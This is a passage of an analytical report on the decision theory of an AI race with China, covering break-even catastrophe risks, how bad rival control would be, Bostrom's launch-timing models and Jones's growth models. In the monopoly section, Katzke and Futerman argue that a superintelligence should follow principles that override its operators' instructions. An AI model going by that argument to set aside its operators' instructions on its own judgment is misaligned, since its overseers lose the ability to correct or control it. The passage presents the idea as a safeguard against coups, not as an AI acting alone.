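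Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes restraint, argued in 2026 that the logic of deterrence fails for AGI unless one's probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", since a rival that secretly built an aligned system would win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. It compares building superintelligence with neither side building it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, building is the better choice up to a risk of 50%. The limit falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

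The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, which makes v equal to 0, 0.8 and 0.98 in the three cases. With q at 50% and r at 0, the break-even formula then gives the same limits of 50%, 10% and 1%. The results match because, under the post's assumption, an even chance of winning or losing is worth exactly as much as neither side building anything. Ash's limit therefore makes sense for somebody who thinks defeat is about as bad as extinction, but is far too high for somebody who thinks extinction is much worse.

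The fullest calculation is in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a blog post that compares an American race for transformative AI with leaving the field to China. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random and averages the results. The table gives the average values the author chose, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and AI built by an international consortium without time pressure is worth 1. The last column multiplies each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

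| Who builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Value if no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, if the United States does not race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the formula, r is 15% and q is 1, because the author assumes that China will build the technology if the United States does not race. The value of v, measured against an American victory, is about 0.89. The break-even risk is therefore 24%, well above the 10% that the author assumed. Racing is still the better choice if the United States wins only half the time, with a value of about 0.75 compared with 0.72 for not racing. The author had expected the opposite result.

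The margin is thin, however, and readers objected to several of the assumptions. One argued that races favour whoever puts the least effort into alignment, whereas in the post a race raises China's risk by only 5 percentage points. The author also personally puts the chance of catastrophe at about 55%, far above the 10% in the model. This need not reverse the conclusion, because somebody so pessimistic would probably also expect a Chinese project to be more dangerous, and if r were 50%, the break-even risk would rise to about 55%.

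Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, on which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and catastrophe is worth −C. This makes v equal to (1 − W + C) ÷ (1 + C). They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, their equations favour pausing while the rival races only if C is above about 8.9, which means a v above about 0.9. By the same equations, a state that considers catastrophe only five times as bad as winning is good should race.

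### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only two options, racing and holding back, but the state may have more. In the blog post's model, trying to persuade China to join a consortium is better than racing if the attempt has a 20% chance of success, but not if it has a 10% chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage supports cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, as much as racing.

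Changing the alternative can even reverse the effect of v. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states that treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, so v is 0. It describes this as unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and says that a higher v could make racing more tempting. In the break-even formula, a higher v favours restraint. The effect differs because racing in the paper's model means abandoning cooperation, so the state that races is the one that risks defeat. In another invented case, a race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the state has a 70% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Racing is then worth about 0.67 if v is 0 and 0.89 if v is 0.8, so a safe agreement has to offer more in the second case to be worth keeping.

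A state can also adjust its speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing labs that choose their pace, and calculates how much safer a month's delay would have to make AI development for a racing lab to accept it. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the lab demands a 1.7% cut in the hazard per month of delay, which is 6.9 times the cut required under a common rule for all the labs. If full speed carries a 75% chance, the lab demands 8.3%, which is 33 times the cut required under a common rule. The paper fits its other parameters to these starting probabilities, so its results are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. They suggest that competitors acting alone would reject many delays that they would want everyone to accept together.

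The value of p is partly a choice. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. A government that uses the formula should therefore compare the best available form of restraint with the safest version of racing that would still win.

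States also make this decision more than once, and may learn more about the risk in between. Suppose a government thinks the risk from racing is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, an average of 20%. Racing now is worth 0.8, while restraint is worth 0.9, using the values in the 10% example. If the government could learn the true risk before choosing, without losing any of its lead, it would race at 2% and hold back at 38%, and its prospects would be worth 0.94. But waiting may help the rival, and at some point another month of research is no longer worth the delay. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a repeated game a state would pause until the gains from further safety work fell below the gains from getting ahead of its rival.

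The danger from the rival also depends on how fast the leading country moves. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), labs in the leading country would agree on a pace slow enough to keep their own risk of catastrophe to 6% if they had no foreign rival. If they kept to that pace with a rival, the rival would overtake them after about 14 months. The common pace that minimizes worldwide risk is faster and still leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, with 24 points from the leading country and 33 from the follower. Extra delay at home can increase the danger from abroad even before the follower overtakes. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but a state that considers only how much slowing down reduces its own risk may misjudge the total.

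Finally, the formula assumes the rival has already decided what to do. If restraint persuades the rival to slow down too, q falls. If racing makes the rival hurry, the state's chance of winning falls and the rival's project becomes more dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' equations for the evenly matched case, a state facing a racing rival should pause only if v is at least about 0.9. If the rival has paused, about 0.6 is enough.

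## How bad rival control would be

The choice between racing and restraint often depends on v, the value of rival control on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. Almost no one who writes about the race gives a figure for v. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global domination the "single greatest risk of AI". If he means that AI could cause nothing worse, his v is 0 or less.

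Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a judgment decides whether a state should go ahead. The United States is close to superintelligence and believes that finishing it carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A state that cares above all about its own survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. But if China would keep control and v is 0.6, a 20% chance of Chinese dominance is only as bad as an 8% chance of catastrophe. That is less than the 10% risk of going ahead, so the United States should stop. Katzke and Futerman offer the example as a prediction of how such a state would behave. They say that from humanity's point of view, survival matters more than American security.

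### The case that it would be terrible

Dictators have always depended on keeping enough soldiers and generals loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and generals can stage a coup. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would end this dependence. Robots programmed to obey one leader could replace the army and the police, and AI systems could check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. No past dictatorship was permanent, but he thinks one with these tools could be, because nobody could overthrow it.

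Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom "because I don't know what the right values are", so his case does not rest on the superiority of American values. A society that allows experiment and competition can discover and correct its mistakes, whereas a party that could enforce its own version of the truth forever would make its mistakes permanent. This is a good argument because it applies even to rulers who mean well.

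He also doubts that China's rulers would mean well. He cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, and police who summon families when a child studying abroad attends a protest. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic similarly calls the Chinese Communist Party the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he identifies four ways an autocracy could use such systems against its citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategists that advise the ruler. Propaganda may do the most to make the autocracy permanent,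 because years of personal persuasion could leave few would-be resisters for surveillance to catch.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei extends the worry to people outside China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), he writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they escaped those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Only the military danger should affect v. The break-even calculation already counts the chance that the rival loses control, so lowering v for the alignment risks would count them twice.

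### The case that it would be far better than extinction

The simplest reply is that people would still be alive. Most people who lived under the worst tyrannies of the 20th century kept working, had children and tried to survive, which suggests they thought their lives worth living. A v below 0 means that it would be better for everyone to die than to live under the rival. That might be true if the rival tortured or enslaved most of humanity forever. Aschenbrenner describes a less extreme world of constant surveillance and enforced belief. Some people would rather die than live in it, but they could not assume everyone else agreed.

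Unlike extinction, rival control may also be reversible, because regimes change. Nazi rule lasted 12 years and communist rule in Russia 74. China remained a one-party state after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but within a few years his successors had abandoned much of his economic programme and people had become considerably freer.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks the case for a grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he wants to know what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the best model at mathematics while China has more AI in its factories. A better model also does not by itself supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained crews that drones need.

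Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. This objection counts against treating Chinese dominance as the certain result of a Chinese lead, but it does not show that dominance would be tolerable. Most of Bauschard's other questions also concern how likely domination is, so they may lower the estimated chance of rival control without raising v. How bad domination would be depends on how long it lasted, how far it reached and what the rival wanted from it.

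### How long it would last

Rival control would come closest to being as bad as extinction if it were permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year would have an even chance of ending within about 69 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. For its rule to be permanent in any serious sense, it would have to reduce that yearly chance almost to zero and keep it there.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how totalitarian rule might last. He argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a founding leader died and less zealous successors took over, partly because those successors could see that freer countries were richer. Under a world government, successors would have no freer countries to compare with their own. New technology might also let a ruler live much longer, or screen possible successors for loyalty.

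Perfectly obedient machines would prevent a rebellion, but they would not necessarily stop a leader from choosing to relax the regime, as Nikita Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's terror without a popular revolt forcing him to. To make the regime permanent, its first leader would have to bind every successor, perhaps by instructing the AI to refuse certain orders after his death. He might hesitate to build an AI that could refuse orders, since it could refuse his own. The regime would also have to keep a superintelligence under control for centuries. If it failed, the result would be the catastrophe that the other side had hoped to avoid by holding back.

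Permanent tyranny is still possible. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they consider lasting totalitarian rule a reasonable fear because superintelligence could make coercion and manipulation more effective. Past regimes are weak evidence about whether such rule could last, because none had superintelligence or ruled the whole world.

### How far it would reach

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most ways, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from threatening their survival. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat those weapons too, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it chose to do. The paper compares a strategic monopoly to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs.

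Even a state with unlimited power would have to decide how much control to impose on other countries. In the 1940s the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic countries and imposed one-party rule on Poland. Finland kept its elections and market economy, but after the war it deferred to Moscow on foreign policy. All of these were forms of domination, but a Finn and an Estonian would have rated what happened to their countries very differently.

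Direct rule used to be expensive, which is one reason empires settled for less control. Superintelligence might make it cheap, since robots and automated surveillance could replace an army of occupation. A dominant state would then have less need to compromise with the people it controlled. But it might also leave them alone, because their labour, land and obedience would be less useful to it.

### What the rival wants

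Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese government and its allies intend, and that they might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he argues that the free world should not stake everything on that. China's treatment of its own citizens is strong evidence of how it would use AI at home, but weaker evidence of how it would govern France or Brazil. Its stated aims for Taiwan, however, give Taiwanese people good reason to expect the worst.

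Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may gain from the story. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War".

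A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and a government that is not racing today could still exploit a decisive advantage if it acquired one. Evidence about China's present AI policy is therefore more useful for predicting whether China will win than for predicting what it would do afterwards. Its behaviour after winning is harder to predict because no government has ever held this much power, and nobody can infer how China would act then from what it did when other states could stop it.

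### Turning these judgments into a value

Rival control could take several forms, so v should be the average of their values, weighted by likelihood. The figures below are invented. The pessimist and the sceptic agree on how bad each outcome would be, but the pessimist expects the rival to make its rule permanent, while the sceptic expects a looser or shorter domination.

| What the rival does with its power | Value | Pessimist's probability | Sceptic's probability |
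|---|---|---|---|
| Controls other countries' foreign and military policy only | 0.8 | 10% | 50% |
| Imposes one-party rule that ends after some decades | 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Imposes one-party rule permanently | 0.2 | 78% | 18% |
| Kills or enslaves most people outside its borders | −1 | 2% | 2% |
| **Average (v)** | | **0.27** | **0.57** |

If the rival has a 50% chance of winning when the state holds back, and would certainly keep control, the pessimist should accept up to about a 37% risk of catastrophe and the sceptic up to about 22%. They disagree about politics and technology, so evidence could in principle bring them closer.

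The worst outcome, mass enslavement, can affect v more than its probability suggests. If it were valued at −10 instead of −1, the sceptic's v would fall from 0.57 to 0.39. With enslavement at −1, even the pessimist's v is above 0, and it would become negative only if the pessimist thought permanent one-party rule was worse than extinction. Someone who defends a negative v therefore has to defend that judgment or show that the rival would probably do something much crueller.

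### An American monopoly

So far, this report has valued a safe win at 1, whatever the winner does with it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption is unreliable. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. But they think winning a race could destroy that democracy.

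Their argument starts from the same premise as the case for racing, that superintelligence can defeat the armed forces of every other country. If it can, it can also defeat any opposition at home. One company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment might control it. Whoever did would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts, the rest of the armed forces and the public. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would last only as long as a handful of people chose to preserve it.

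Soldiers may refuse an illegal order, which gives a constitution some protection when a president ignores it. A superintelligence that simply obeyed its operators would provide no such protection. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Lawyers, political philosophers and engineers would need to settle those principles, build them into the system and find a way to check that it followed them, all of which needs time and public scrutiny. Racing requires speed and secrecy, so even a state that kept control of its system would probably finish it without having done this work.

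They also raise a deeper doubt, taken from the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. Republics protect their citizens by dividing power so that each part can restrain the others. It is hard to see what could restrain the part that controls a superintelligence. If nothing could, the best result might be an enlightened despotism, and a race to save democracy from authoritarianism would have been misguided.

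Several advocates of American leadership accept some of this. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use it, and hopes that the United States will rely on the wisdom of its founders. Amodei worries that there would be too few "fingers on the button", because a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, although The Decoder points out that his company's work for the American government could still strengthen autocracy at home. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also considers AI companies a source of danger. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the concentration of power in one person or company one of the two major risks of AI.

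An advocate of racing can reply that the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, whereas in China one party already controls the state. A group trying to seize power in Washington would have to overcome these institutions, which China lacks. This is a reason to think tyranny is less likely after an American victory, but the institutions would need to act before the superintelligent system was finished.

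The effect on the decision can be large. Suppose that v is 0.5, that the rival has an even chance of winning if the state holds back, and that the rival would not lose control of its system. The break-even risk is then 25%. Now suppose that a win after a race has a 20% chance of ending in tyranny at home, that a slower win has a 5% chance, and that tyranny at home is as bad as rival control. The break-even risk falls to about 18%. It would fall much less if domestic tyranny were equally likely after either kind of win, so most of the drop depends on Katzke and Futerman's claim that racing makes tyranny more likely.

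### Russell, Hook and "better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated a similar choice in a 1958 exchange in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell wanted both sides to disarm under international control. If the Soviet Union refused, he was willing for the West to give up its nuclear weapons alone, even if communists then came to dominate the world. He argued that humanity could eventually recover from communism, as it had from terrible conquests such as the Mongols', but could not recover from extinction.

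Hook replied that survival was not the highest value. People who would accept anything to stay alive would end up betraying everything else they cared about, and a life under totalitarian rule might not be worth that. But he did not want a war either, and he thought the West could probably avoid both. Soviet leaders wanted to survive too, so they would hold back as long as they believed that the West would fight. If the West announced that it preferred surrender, they would have good reason to demand it.

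American anti-communists put Hook's side of the argument more crudely as "better dead than Red", and their opponents answered "better Red than dead". Russell had not always favored survival at any price. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that he once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although historians disagree about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one. He later explained that in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few or no atomic bombs, the West could have fought it without ending civilization, but that this was no longer true by 1958. On that account, he could have kept the same view of communism and changed his mind only about the danger of resisting it.

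In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had to act on such a judgment when he learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade to force their removal, and later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

If Kennedy deliberately accepted a one-in-three risk of nuclear war, the trade was astonishing, because Soviet missiles in Cuba were a much smaller loss than Soviet control of the United States would have been. He may have believed that backing down would lead to worse demands later, for example over Berlin. He may also not have calculated the figure carefully, since he was describing his feelings after the event. He did work to lower the risk. He chose a blockade over an immediate air strike, promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.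 The crisis is poor evidence that a one-in-three risk was acceptable, but it shows that a leader who feared nuclear war could still take steps he thought might well cause one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that the reasoning behind "better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they write that the result would be "global Russian roulette" if several powers did so. If two states each launched a system with an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be 19%.

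### Where the comparison fails

"Better dead than Red" is a worse guide to AI than it was to nuclear strategy in two respects. First, Hook could hope that a willingness to fight would make fighting unnecessary, because a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy for decades without being used. A state that builds a superintelligence risks losing control of it immediately, so being willing to take that risk does not help the state avoid it unless the threat alone persuades the rival to stop. Second, a nuclear war might have left many survivors, particularly with the arsenals of 1962, whereas a hostile superintelligence could prevent any recovery.

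Other differences favour racing. If the West had disarmed in 1958, it would have removed the main cause of a nuclear war between the superpowers, but a state that gives up superintelligence remains exposed to its rival's mistakes. Russell could also point to a long history of tyrannies that ended, and the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 seems to support him. But the Soviet Union never ruled the world, and its leaders and citizens could always compare their lives with those of people outside. If superintelligence made a world tyranny permanent, Russell's best argument for surrender, that tyrannies end, would no longer apply.

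### Citizens of other countries

The scale for v treats victory by one's own state as the best outcome, which many people would dispute. Amodei acknowledges that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. A Uyghur or a dissident in Beijing might well prefer an American victory. A Chinese official would disagree. Amodei has written that military superiority through AI could bring democracies an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote, and the official would associate 1991 with the end of the Soviet Union, a fellow communist state.

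People in third countries face domination whoever wins. Kumari, writing from New Delhi, asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if the United States and China set the pace. Suppose an Indian citizen values a world without a dominant power at 1, American dominance at 0.7, Chinese dominance at 0.5 and catastrophe at 0. If American racing guaranteed an American victory and American restraint gave each country an even chance of winning, she should want the United States to race only if the risk of catastrophe was below about 14%. An American who valued an American victory at 1 and a Chinese victory at 0.5 would accept up to 25%. Someone who thought American and Chinese dominance equally bad would accept no extra risk to decide which country won.

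Third countries would also disagree with each other. A Chinese victory could end Taiwan's self-government within months, and many people there would rate it worse than most Americans do. A government friendly with Beijing and resentful of Washington might prefer a Chinese victory. Extinction would kill all of these people, so those who see little difference between the possible winners have the least to gain from the risk that a race would impose on them.

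## Whose lives and which future count

A government with no rival might still accept some risk of catastrophe, because superintelligence could cure diseases and make people much richer. How much risk those benefits justify depends on whose lives the government counts. If it counts only people alive today, it can defend accepting a surprisingly high risk, but the acceptable risk is usually far lower if it also counts everyone who might be born later.

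### People alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view would also count people whose existence depends on what we do now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die within about a century.

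His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might stop ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as:

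(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom has warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The model shows only that a launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and it leaves out how the gains are shared and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. The paper says that the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

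Bostrom's figures refer to extinction, whereas catastrophe in this report includes permanent disempowerment. People might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so he thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than those figures, perhaps 100%. A chance that high would be tolerable only if the survivors lived long and decent lives under a system nobody controlled.

### Why waiting lowers the limit

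A patient who prefers a dangerous operation to certain death should still postpone it if surgeons are improving quickly. Comparing only acting now with never acting leaves out the option of waiting, so it overstates how much risk people should tolerate.

In Bostrom's basic timing model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and research halves it every year, waiting for the first year is clearly worthwhile, because the risk falls by 10 percentage points while about 2.5% of people die. Later years bring smaller cuts, and the best time to launch is after about 2.6 years, when the risk is 3.4%. If research removes only 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. The limit of 97% applies only if research makes no progress.

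Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, also makes people more cautious. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch then falls from 97% to 44%. Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects a very long life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged.

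The table gives results from a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that includes both effects and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Risk at launch | Best delay if the risk is now 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 20% | 32 years | 58% |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 18% | 12.5 years | 21% |
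| 50% | 2.3 years | 4% | 4.2 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.3% | 1.8 years | 1.3% |

Most of the delays are short. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if research is very slow, waiting achieves little. Decades of delay make sense only when the danger is very high and research is slow but still useful.

However, the model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because many people are young and will mostly die decades from now. Using this rate in the basic formula lowers the level of risk at which it is best to launch from about 19% to about 6%, if research removes 10% of the risk a year.

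Averages also hide disagreements between people. By the same formula and at the same pace of research, an old person who expects to live another eight years should want to launch once the risk is below 54%, while a young person who expects to live another 60 should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

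He also considers when a pause would do the most good. He assumes that safety improves fastest in the first few months after AGI exists, because researchers could learn a lot by studying a finished system before releasing it widely. His models often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, a policy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, with AGI available immediately and a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years.

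### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In his basic example, a government must decide how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year.

The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with consuming more. Suppose another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and puts 1% of the value of life at risk. Running the AI for that year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. If a year of life is initially worth six times yearly consumption, the AI is worth running at first. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so eventually the government should switch the AI off.

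With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the government should stop the AI after 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much as they did at the start, and they have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the government should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the AI carried a risk of 2% a year, the government should never switch it on, because a year of life is already worth more than five times yearly consumption.

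Medical benefits raise the acceptable risk considerably, because a rich person has little use for more money but would still benefit from another 40 years of life. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI can reduce mortality. Much of the case for accepting a high risk therefore rests on longer lives, which superintelligence might provide but nobody has shown to be possible.

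Jones has also calculated how much a society should spend to reduce the danger. In his simulations for *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk*, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP, about twice what he says was spent on mitigating Covid-19. The figure rises substantially if people care even modestly about future generations. In some simulations the best level is zero, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. A generation that would accept a large risk for itself may still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing it.

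### Future generations

On the impersonal view, extinction is much worse than the deaths of 8 billion people, because nobody would be born afterwards. Bostrom helped make this argument famous. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies at least 10 million billion future lives.

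At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay in developing superintelligence. If superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, someone who counts only existing people should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 8 percentage points, because 620 million is about 8% of the world's population. Someone who counts 10 million billion future lives equally should accept the delay for a cut of about six in 100 million.

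Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligence accounts for the chance that humanity goes extinct from another cause while it waits. The model assumes that each year brings some risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that an aligned superintelligence would end that risk for good. The only goal considered is to maximize humanity's chance of reaching that point. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve the odds of success by a proportion equal to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

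If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and safety research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, humanity should launch superintelligence when the AI risk falls to about 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take nearly 40 years, compared with about nine in Bostrom's basic model. If the other dangers carried only a 0.01% yearly risk, humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to about 0.1%, which would take about 60 years.

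The impersonal view can favour speed if the world is dangerous enough without superintelligence. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, before he became known for advocating a race, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. In Binder's formula, a larger background danger also justifies a riskier launch, but it has to be very large to justify a launch with a 10% or 20% risk.

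### Citizens of one country

Governments usually give priority to their own citizens. This doesn't affect a calculation based on average life expectancy, because extinction would kill every American as well as everybody else, but it greatly affects a limit based on the number of deaths. Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year allows 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. A government that accepted the same number of deaths but counted only the 340 million people in the United States, ignoring the 96% of people at risk who live elsewhere, would allow a risk of about one in 4 million a year, some 24 times higher.

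A national view also increases the background risk in Binder's model, because a state can be conquered or destroyed in a war that humanity survives. If a government thought its country had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then under the model's formula it should launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. A planner for all of humanity, facing a background risk of 0.1%, would wait until the AI risk fell to about 1%. Binder found this worrying, since it means that governments acting rationally for their own survival would risk everyone else's.

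Some nationalists care about future citizens too. They have as much reason as anyone to fear extinction, but they may also think that permanent foreign rule would end their nation. Counting future generations therefore doesn't necessarily make them favour restraint.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Häggström objects that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the paper. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were ill or believed the offer was real. Still, anyone who wants to impose a gamble on people who would reject it needs a better argument than a higher life expectancy. Häggström also complains that the paper leaves out consent, which is a separate question from whether the gamble is good.

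Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong argued that even a view that counts only existing people should give weight to the future, because existing people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing this person-affecting view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, complicated ethics, and that it helps to examine each part separately. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

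That last reply only partly answers the objection, because parents and children who are alive today are already in the calculation. Even a modest concern for people not yet born can change the result. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If people were willing to give up a tenth of the life expectancy they could gain under the basic model, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

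Whether people have that concern is disputed. One reader cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. Bostrom has argued that governments spend much less on the distant future than on their current citizens. But governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. And a person can care a lot that some people are born in 2300 while caring little about how many.

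Another objection concerns a hypothetical deal that would kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, since average life expectancy is the same. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, and extinction seems worse, because the survivors of the deal could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his model leaves out, which is also a reason not to set a limit on risk using the model alone.

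Medicine might also allow people to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without it. He doubts that medicine will advance that quickly, but he does not estimate the probability. Anyone who considers such a breakthrough likely should accept less risk from AI than his main results suggest.

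### What each view implies for racing

The medical argument favours building superintelligence early, whoever builds it, so it gives little support to racing. A Chinese superintelligence could discover the same cures as an American one. Suppose that if the United States held back, China would build superintelligence six months later than the United States would have, with the same risk of catastrophe, and would share the cures. About 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, would die during those six months. Someone who cared only about life expectancy should therefore accept about 0.4 percentage points of extra risk of catastrophe to have the cures six months earlier.

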